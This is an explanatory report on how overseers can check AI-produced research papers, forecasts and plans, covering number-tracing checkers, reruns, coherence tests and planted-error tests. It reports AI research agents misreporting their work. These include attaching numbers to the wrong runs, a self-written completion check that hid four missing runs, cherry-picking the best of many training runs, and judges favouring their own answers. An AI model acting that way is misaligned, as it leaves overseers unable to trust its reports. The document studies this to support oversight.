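The grading was very strict, since a paper failed if it missed even one condition. GPT-6 Astra's own papers met on average 97.8% of the integrity conditions and 83.6% of the others, but none passed overall. The judge found that 128 of the 135 papers had inadequate files or records, but that only 83 missed scientific targets. The zero pass rate therefore doesn't mean that every finding was false.

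Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work in 58 of them. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings each, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. The program checked against the faulty schedule, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete although four planned runs had never started. Checking against the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

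### What the conditions leave open

A paper could meet every condition and still be wrong, for example if the agent described a simulation accurately and copied its output correctly, but the simulation contained a bug that nobody anticipated. The experiment provides no evidence about how often this would happen, because no paper met all the conditions.

An unnecessary condition may also reject good work. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full data set. The method also missed its target for sample efficiency and did worse on all three new materials. Sol acknowledged these shortfalls and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure to try another approach. But if no method could have reached the target, an accurate report of the failure would have been the correct finding, and it would still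 have failed the rubric.

The rubrics don't measure importance either. The scientists had already decided that each question was worth studying, so the judge didn't have to. If an agent chose its own question, someone would have to make that decision, and an unexpected discovery might not fit any condition written beforehand.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers that failed on integrity as "not honest". To find out whether the agents had mostly invented numbers or misreported real ones, Alfaqeeh and colleagues first went through all 540 gradings. The agents mostly failed conditions that compare the paper with the work. For example, one agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when it had used nine.

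The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and 6 had no source in the available files. Misattributed numbers made up 47 of the 53 unsupported ones. The sample overrepresented numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the misattributed share at 81%.

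One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but the number came from a run of the unconstrained baseline. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of how many extra operations its method needed, but the only matching entry in its files was for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source may have innocent explanations, because an agent can calculate a number while writing without saving the calculation.

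Two annotators labelled 48 of the numbers independently, with a kappa of 0.89. The labels for the rest are less certain. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% stayed the same. Every change was towards "wrong source", so misattribution may be slightly more common than reported.

### Finding the right run

An automatic check can search the agent's files for each number in the paper, but in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check. The files contain so many numbers that about 88% of deliberately altered values also matched one.

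Their own checker also looks at the words around a number:

1. It takes a number from the paper with the surrounding text, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same number.
3. It scores how many words the text shares with each entry's label.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 or 0.4593 in place of 0.4583.
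5. It certifies the original number only if its best score reaches a fixed threshold and beats the scores of all ten altered ones.

If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

Suppose the text around the number has 16 words and the label has 4. The score is 0.25 if all four label words appear in the text, and 0.06 if only one does. The threshold is 0.12, so at least three have to match.

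One agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker certified this number because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another agent reported an encoder result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in that agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

Annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) came from the right source. But it certified only an estimated 23% of all reported results. An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other were also traceable, so an overseer who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

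Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An overseer could use the checker to certify as many numbers as possible and a model to choose which of the rest a person should look at first.

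### How much the result depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers and those of other agents, and its own did best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions on the same conditions, using different software to run the model. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, although each was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again. With Claude as the judge, there would probably have been fewer than 114 failures out of 135.

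The ranking seems more reliable than the pass rates. Both judges found the fewest problems in the OpenAI agents' papers. The checker, which doesn't use a language model, also certified a much larger share of those agents' numbers when the researchers ran it on 99 submissions.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Numbers certified by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
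| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 14% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 54–67% | 8–17% |

*The first two columns of figures use GPT-6 Astra's verdicts. The last is an average over the papers that the checker could process.*

Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but poorly with the checker. Each paper's rubric had only two or three conditions about tracing numbers, so the judge probably examined a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly while many of its other numbers were harder to trace, but they didn't label enough of its numbers to test this.

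### Did the agent use five seeds?

Suppose the tutoring paper gives an average gain of 9 points, and the logs for the five seeds in claim (d) show estimated gains of 4, 6, 5, 9 and 6 points, which average 6. A search of the files would find the 9, but only as the result of a single seed.

The official should check that there are five logs with five different seeds, that the other settings are the same in each, and that the average of their results matches the paper. It also helps to look for extra runs, because an agent that ran 20 seeds and reported the best five could supply five genuine logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

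Logs are weaker evidence if the agent can edit them. The official can avoid this problem by having the computer system that hosts the agent log every run in a place the agent can't edit.

### Running the work again

If the agent kept no logs, someone can rerun its code on the same data. This is also useful when logs exist, because it can expose missing files or results that depend on one particular machine.

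SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried this on a large scale in July 2026. It reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference that had received 23,918 submissions. SAI finished rerunning 105 of them, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article. In 34 of these papers, more than 40% of the claims reproduced, and in only eight did more than 80% reproduce. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced.

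Many claims failed because SAI couldn't complete the experiment. Code didn't run, files were missing, and four papers depended on models that were no longer online. When SAI left out experiments that didn't run, stopped early or exceeded its hardware limits, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Other papers contained clear errors. One claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

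SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper at Google Cloud's public prices. It would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

A failed rerun can also be the fault of the person or agent who attempted it. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the conference. An automatic judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. An overseer should therefore find out why a rerun failed before rejecting the paper.

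Reading the code takes fewer resources than running all of it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 conference papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. In only 8% of the sample could it locate code for every result it traced. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, though they considered others trivial. Mismatches between paper and code are therefore not specific to papers written by AI agents.

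Economics journals often require authors to publish their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to rerun 4,452 such packages. The model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of them (78%). A discrepancy in an appendix may not affect the main result, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions were wrong. The model also rewrote calculations in 496 articles to run more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy.

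Even a perfect rerun repeats any flaw in the data or the method. Bishop (2026) makes this point in *Trust in data* about the packages that the World Bank now publishes with its reports. Bishop's example is a study that measured the age of ideas in medical research by when words and phrases first appeared in print. Someone could reproduce its counts exactly and still doubt that a new word marks a new idea.

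### What only new data can settle

Suppose the official has corrected the number of pupils in claim (b), found five genuine logs and repeated the analysis successfully. The official then knows that 19 pupils gave the tutoring an average rating of 3.47. The rating measures how much they liked the tutoring, not whether it raised their scores.

Test results from the same pupils would be more relevant to claim (e), but the pupils might have improved without the tutoring. To estimate its effect, researchers need to compare them with a similar group that wasn't tutored, preferably with pupils assigned to the two groups at random. If the agent never made this comparison, an overseer can't get it by checking the existing files.

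A made-up calculation shows how much more an overseer can learn from a new trial than from a rerun. Suppose one in ten new tutoring methods works, and a good trial finds a benefit for 80% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. After one positive trial, the odds that the method works are

(1/9) × (0.80/0.05) = 16/9,

or a probability of 64%. A rerun can rule out a mistake in the calculations. But if the calculations were already correct, it leaves the 64% unchanged, because the same data give the same result whether or not the method works. A second positive trial with new pupils multiplies the odds by 16 again and raises the probability to 97%. If the second trial finds no benefit, the probability falls to 27%.

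The new trial must be large enough. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, researchers need roughly

16 / *d*²

pupils in each of two groups. Two groups of ten could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be enormous for a teaching method. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 pupils per group, or 800 in total.

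If whole classes receive the tutoring, the trial has to be even larger, because pupils with the same teacher tend to have similar results. The formula for the effective number of votes gives only 5.4 independent pupils for a class of 25 if the correlation between classmates is 0.15. The trial would then need about 3,700 pupils.

Two trials can also share a flaw. If both use a reading test written by the designers of the tutoring method, both may show gains that would disappear on another test. A result is more convincing when sceptical researchers have tried to refute it in different ways and failed. In 1953 the geochemist Clair Patterson used a new technique to date the Earth at 4.5 billion years, 1.2 billion more than earlier estimates. Patterson recalled that some of the best critics in the world tried to destroy this number and failed (The New York Times, 2026).

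The school authority can't wait for a large trial, but it can use the roll-out to collect the missing data. If it draws lots to choose which half of the schools start in the first year, the other half will serve as a comparison group until they start.

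## What can be verified about a forecast or a plan before the outcome is known?

Nobody can yet measure the outcome that claim (f) predicts, because the three-year roll-out hasn't begun. The official can still look for contradictions among the agent's forecasts and check whether each step of its plan could follow the one before. The authority can also organise the roll-out so that evidence about the forecast arrives while there is still time to change the plan.

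### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some rules of probability hold whatever happens later. The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the chance that scores rise by at least ten points can't exceed the chance that they rise by at least five. An overseer can check a forecast against these rules, as with the metamorphic relations for sines.

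Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.60 that scores will rise and, in a separate conversation, 0.55 that they won't. A bettor could treat these numbers as the prices of two tickets, each paying $1 if its event happens. The bettor sells the agent both tickets for $1.15 and pays out $1 on exactly one, gaining $0.15 whether or not scores rise. If the two forecasts summed to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

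A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that forecasts for a finite set of events are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all, exactly when no Dutch book exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. In the example, the bettor stakes half a unit on each ticket and gains 0.075, which is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent pair, 0.525 and 0.475.

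As with the sines, the contradiction doesn't reveal which forecast is wrong. The 0.60 may have been excellent and the 0.55 careless.

### How often do models contradict themselves?

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when people can't verify the answers themselves. They put several hundred forecasting questions to two OpenAI models and counted large violations of four consistency rules.

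| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

*Share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.*

Random variation between answers accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well, its negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its failures on the rewording test rose to 17.3%. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. In one position, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

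Newer models pass most of the simple tests. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in at most 10% of cases. But on a dose-response test, which checks whether probabilities move in the right direction as a cause gets stronger, they reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of cases.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder test, the law of total probability:

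P(*X*) = Σ P(*z*) P(*X* | *z*).

For example, suppose the tutoring agent gives an 80% chance that the authority can recruit enough tutors. It forecasts a 75% chance of success if the authority can and a 20% chance if it can't. These forecasts imply an overall chance of success of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20% = 64%. If the agent directly forecasts an overall chance of 80%, its forecasts are inconsistent.

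Potash gave seven current models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average from the values implied by their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

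The way an overseer asks for forecasts also affects how coherent they are. Andrews and Sarkar had GPT-OSS-120B forecast the next day's return on a stock. Its forecasts became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 related questions at once. The forecasts in the tutoring paper appear side by side, so their agreement is weak evidence. The official would learn more by asking for each one again in a new conversation.

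### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the average of

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their later Brier scores. With ten consistency rules combined, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The best single rule, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92, was that the probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times that of the second given the first. The negation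 rule was much less reliable, with correlations from −0.36 to 0.67.

This relationship arises partly because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out those with Brier scores worse than 0.25. In Andrews and Sarkar's larger comparison of 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. However, a large difference in coherence can accompany a small difference in accuracy. Guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

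These correlations help an overseer choose between forecasters, but not between one forecaster's answers. Potash's problems had exact answers, which made it possible to test the second use. Within each model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. For Gemini, the direct answer was usually worse than the value calculated from its other answers. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the calculated value was worse on average.

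### Coherent and badly wrong

Suppose the agent forecasts a 95% chance that scores will rise and a 5% chance that they won't. These forecasts are coherent, but if the method is useless and scores stay the same, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and against whom no bettor could build a Dutch book.

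A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass most coherence checks. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used, including negation.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to fit a consistency rule better, but found no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with forecasts from a version of GPT-5.1 that could search the news. They trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every violation but worsened the Brier score by 4%.

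The trained model had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions as well as the rules of probability. Without the written reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from evidence in the reasoning that the rules alone can't supply.

### Checking a plan against a model of the world

A plan is a different kind of claim, that certain actions will lead from the present situation to a goal. A program called a plan validator can check this claim if someone has described the actions formally. Each description lists an action's preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, which become true after it. Researchers usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

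For example, a van is at a school, a box of reading tests is at a depot, and the goal is to have the tests at the school. The agent proposes four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the depot | Van at school, road open | Van at depot |
| 2. Load the tests | Van at depot, tests at depot | Tests in van |
| 3. Drive to the school | Van at depot, road open | Van at school |
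| 4. Unload the tests | Van at school, tests in van | Tests at school |

The validator described in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks each action's preconditions against the current state, then checks whether the plan reaches its goal. It would accept these four steps. If the agent put step 2 first, the validator would reject the plan at once because the van isn't at the depot. If the agent left out step 4, the remaining actions would all be possible, but the plan would fail the goal check. The validator needs no reference plan, so it can accept a valid plan that nobody had thought of.

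A plan validator's verdict depends on the description it is given. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a missing object or starting fact can make a task invalid or unsolvable, which planning software will usually reveal. A false fact can be harder to notice. If the description lists a road as open when it is closed, the validator will accept a plan that fails at the first step.

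No trustworthy description exists for the tutoring roll-out. Someone could write an action called "tutor pupils" with the effect "scores rise", and the validator would confirm that the plan raises scores. But that result would depend on the assumption that tutoring raises scores, which is what the official wants to find out. A validator could still check the practical parts of the plan, such as whether tutors finish their training before they start work.

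### Can a model check its own plan?

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether a language model could replace a plan validator. They gave GPT-4 a set of 100 tasks from Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved 40% in one attempt and 55% when it criticised and revised its own plans. It solved 87% when VAL, an established validator, pointed out the first error in each attempt.

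Much of that gain came from having a reliable check on which plans to accept, rather than from the criticism. When the researchers repeated the original request up to 25 times until VAL accepted a plan, GPT-4 solved 72%. As a judge, GPT-4 had a false acceptance rate of 19% and a false rejection rate of 15%. In a version of Blocksworld with obscure names for the actions, it rejected 97% of the valid plans.

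In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used self-critique to raise the Blocksworld success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with a validator. The prompt told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. The model also criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote.

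On larger problems, the researchers removed parts of the prompt one after another, without using the vote. Accuracy fell from 79.5% with the full prompt to 74.4% without the description of the actions, and to 64.0% without the detailed instructions as well. When the prompt no longer asked the model to verify each action, accuracy was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for its first attempts. Most of the errors that remained after self-critique were invalid plans that the model had accepted.

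Current models need less help to produce valid plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks without tools and checked every plan with the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the original tasks. These results show that models can plan well in a fully described world, but don't measure how well they judge plans.

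### The arithmetic of long plans

If a plan has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, and the plan needs all of them, its chance of success is

*r*ⁿ.

If a plan has fifty steps and each is 98% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). For a 90% chance, each step would have to be 99.8% reliable. One valid plan that GPT-5 produced for Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps. To have a 50% chance of completing a plan that long without an error, a planner could average no more than about one error per 2,500 steps.

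The formula can be too pessimistic if the failures aren't independent. If a misunderstanding ruins every step in 2% of plans and nothing else goes wrong, each step is still 98% reliable, and so is the whole plan. The formula can also be too pessimistic if the agent notices failed steps and repairs them. If a check after each step catches nine out of ten failures and the agent always repairs those, only 0.2% of steps remain faulty, and the chance that all fifty succeed rises to about 90%.

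False alarms accumulate too. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject at least one step in 64% of flawless fifty-step plans. Frequent checks are therefore most useful when they are reliable or when rechecking a rejected step takes little effort.

Checking a plan's steps reveals more than judging the whole plan when each step has clear conditions and later steps depend on earlier ones. It also shows which step to fix. But some faults appear only when the steps are considered together. Each school's budget may be reasonable even though the total exceeds what the authority can spend, or two schools may need the same tutor on the same morning. The official has to check these shared limits across the entire plan.

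Evidence on long agent runs is less encouraging than the Blocksworld results. The research agents that Lee, Kim and colleagues studied were usually too lenient when they checked their own work. Ma and colleagues found that an outside judge can fail when a long record doesn't fit into its input.

### Arranging for a later verdict

An overseer who can't yet check a forecast can make it easy to check later by requiring a date, a measurable outcome and a rule for deciding doubtful cases. "Tutoring will help" is too vague, but it could be restated as a 70% chance that pupils in tutored schools will score at least five points higher on average than pupils in comparison schools on a named test at the end of the third year.

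The scoring rule should also reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term but can make the first one zero by reporting *p* = *q*. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to exaggerate, but one who wants the authority to adopt the plan still does.

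One outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. A 70% forecast may have been right even if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 70% for many independent events and another gives 50% for the same events. The expected difference between their average Brier scores reaches twice its standard error after about 84 events. The official should therefore ask the agent for many short-term forecasts about the roll-out as well as the one for its final year.

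A track record of forecasts takes time to build. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Tests on past events are faster, but information about the outcomes can leak into them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Recent AI systems have good records on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several of them can't be statistically distinguished from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. A new system has to wait 50 days to enter the main ranking. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026)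 describes a newer direct contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A good record over weeks or months is some reason to listen to an agent, but it is weaker evidence about its forecasts three years ahead.

Coherence tests can expose contradictions in forecasts before the events occur, but the forecasts' accuracy will remain unknown until then. Andrews and Sarkar applied their tests to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years away, and Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 tests from questions that resolve by or in 2028.

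### A three-year roll-out in stages

The school authority could turn claim (f) into dated predictions. For example, the schools should have held 90% of the planned sessions by the end of the first term. Pupils in the schools that started first should score at least two points higher than pupils in the schools still waiting by the end of the first year. Drawing lots for the starting order makes this comparison fair.

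The second milestone is more informative because schools could hold every session of a useless course. Suppose the official gives the roll-out a 50% chance of reaching its final goal. If successful roll-outs meet the first-year target 80% of the time and unsuccessful ones 30% of the time, meeting it raises the chance to 73% and missing it lowers the chance to 22%. The authority should decide beforehand what it will do in each case, since it may be tempted to excuse a poor result after spending the money.

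It also has to be able to act on the result. One-year contracts for tutors would let it stop after the first year, though they may cost more than three-year contracts. If the method works, waiting also deprives pupils in the later schools of it for a year.

Some forecasts are never scored. If the authority cancels the roll-out because of a pessimistic forecast, nobody will find out what the roll-out would have achieved. Fluri and colleagues point out that forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict, which their tests don't account for.

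Claim (f) can't be fully checked until three years have passed. By then some of the pupils will have left school, and if the tutoring didn't work, the authority can't give them back the lessons they missed for it. The final result can help the authority decide whether to trust the agent next time, but it will come too late if the authority has to decide now whether to sign a three-year contract.

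## How can a checker be tested when the answers are unknown?

An overseer can measure a check's error rate only on outputs already known to be right or wrong, which don't need checking. For a new proof or the tutoring paper, the overseer has to estimate the error rate from other cases where the answer is known.

The overseer can estimate a checker's accuracy by comparing several judges' votes, but this fails if the judges share a mistake. The overseer can also make wrong outputs on purpose and count how many the checker catches, or pay experts to decide whether a small sample of the real outputs is correct.

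### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, a researcher changes a document in known ways and counts how many of the changes a checker reports. The checker's *recall* is the share of those changes it reports.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Current models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made subtler changes. One deleted a statistical step that a meta-analysis needs, and another deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

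The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the weakest, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Three runs of the same model found no more than one run did, so the gain came from combining different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing.

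The test didn't measure false alarms. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and found 66 planted errors. Litvak didn't check the other comments, some of which may have been right, since the original papers had flaws too. An overseer who plants errors should also have someone examine a sample of the checker's other comments.

### Economics papers with one error each

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, faced this problem after their project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies, far too many to review by hand. To choose an automatic checker, they drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and tested how many errors of these types each model could find.

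Recall rose from about 30% for the first reasoning models to 99% for Codex 5.6 Sol about eighteen months later, in July 2026. In February 2026 the best models still missed one error in six. The lowest price of checking with 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one error each. Recall fell when a paper contained several, as AI-written papers often do. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist reporting that an AI checker found errors in all 1,000 of the project's papers and severe errors in 842. Some of these findings may be false alarms. The Economist and the company Refine also checked 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

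Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also looked at the checkers' confidence scores. If a checker were right about 99% of the papers it passed with 99% confidence, an overseer could accept those papers and send only the doubtful ones to a person. The scores were too inaccurate for this, so an overseer can't use high recall alone to decide which papers can skip human review.

The researchers measured precision, the share of a checker's complaints that are correct, with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. They also don't claim that CRED covers every error a paper could contain.

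They argue that a good checker should be able to verify all of a paper's statements that have a ground truth. Their example is a paper that reports downloading data from the US Census Bureau, running a certain regression and finding that a policy had an effect of 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. A checker with the data and code could confirm that the data came from the Bureau and that the regression gives those numbers. This wouldn't establish whether the policy caused the effect, because that depends on assumptions that may not be testable with the data.

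### Damaging good answers

Researchers can use a similar method to test judges that compare two answers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took good answers from an existing collection and damaged copies of them, so no person had to label which answer was better. A program dropped sentences from the end, shuffled sentences, altered numbers, removed names or added repetition. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

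KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages.

| Language | Good answer preferred | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

The judge did clearly worse in Swahili, where reversing the order changed more than half of its verdicts. With only ten original answers per language, the smaller differences mean little.

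KC also damaged records of agents' work, for example by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The method assumes every change makes the answer worse, which may not be true if a program drops an unnecessary last sentence. A judge that fails such a test is probably unsuitable. But because the program makes only crude changes, a judge that passes may still overlook subtle faults, such as a plausible false claim.

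### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Authors usually correct the mistakes they notice, so the errors left in a finished paper tend to be ones that looked right to them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that in AI-written work, the checker may share the mistaken belief behind an error. A planted error is less likely to come from such a shared belief.

Recall also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a checker finds 90% of arithmetic mistakes and 30% of omissions. Its recall is 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. If four fifths of the errors in real papers are omissions and the rest are arithmetic mistakes, its recall there is only 42%. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the types and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each type is.

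Tests on natural errors have given much lower figures. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The 21.1% recall isn't far below the 30% that early reasoning models reached on CRED, so it is weak evidence of a gap.

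*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tested several models on four published theory papers containing errors that Toda had helped to find or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Only a month later, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED. The two results are hard to compare because four papers is a very small sample, Toda used earlier models, and finding a gap in a theoretical proof may be harder than finding a fault in a policy evaluation. A fair comparison would test the same checkers on planted and natural errors from the same field.

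Natural errors are hard to collect without favouring the ones that AI can find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers, and people validated its findings. According to a Chinese news article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), the model flagged 4.7 errors per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas. Most errors may actually be there, or the model may just be best at finding that kind.

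Rerunning an analysis can reveal errors that a reader would miss. Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and their colleagues re-examined 110 papers in economics and political science for *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024) and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, not counting minor issues. A checker that reads only the paper could miss many of these errors, even if it did well on errors planted in the text.

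### Do results on solved problems carry over to harder ones?

A judge's error rate on solved problems is a poor guide to its error rate on harder ones, because its verdicts can fall to chance level on questions it can't answer itself. An overseer can check for this by sorting the test problems by difficulty and comparing error rates. If the false acceptance rate rises from 5% on the easiest third to 15% on the middle third and 30% on the hardest, the 17% average probably understates the rate on an open problem.

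Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove its bias towards its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that judges favoured their own answers on questions they had got wrong, and that stronger models did so more when they erred. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of this apparent bias arises because judges make more mistakes on such questions anyway. When it allowed for these mistakes, the measured bias dropped substantially. On either account, a judge is least reliable on questions it got wrong itself.

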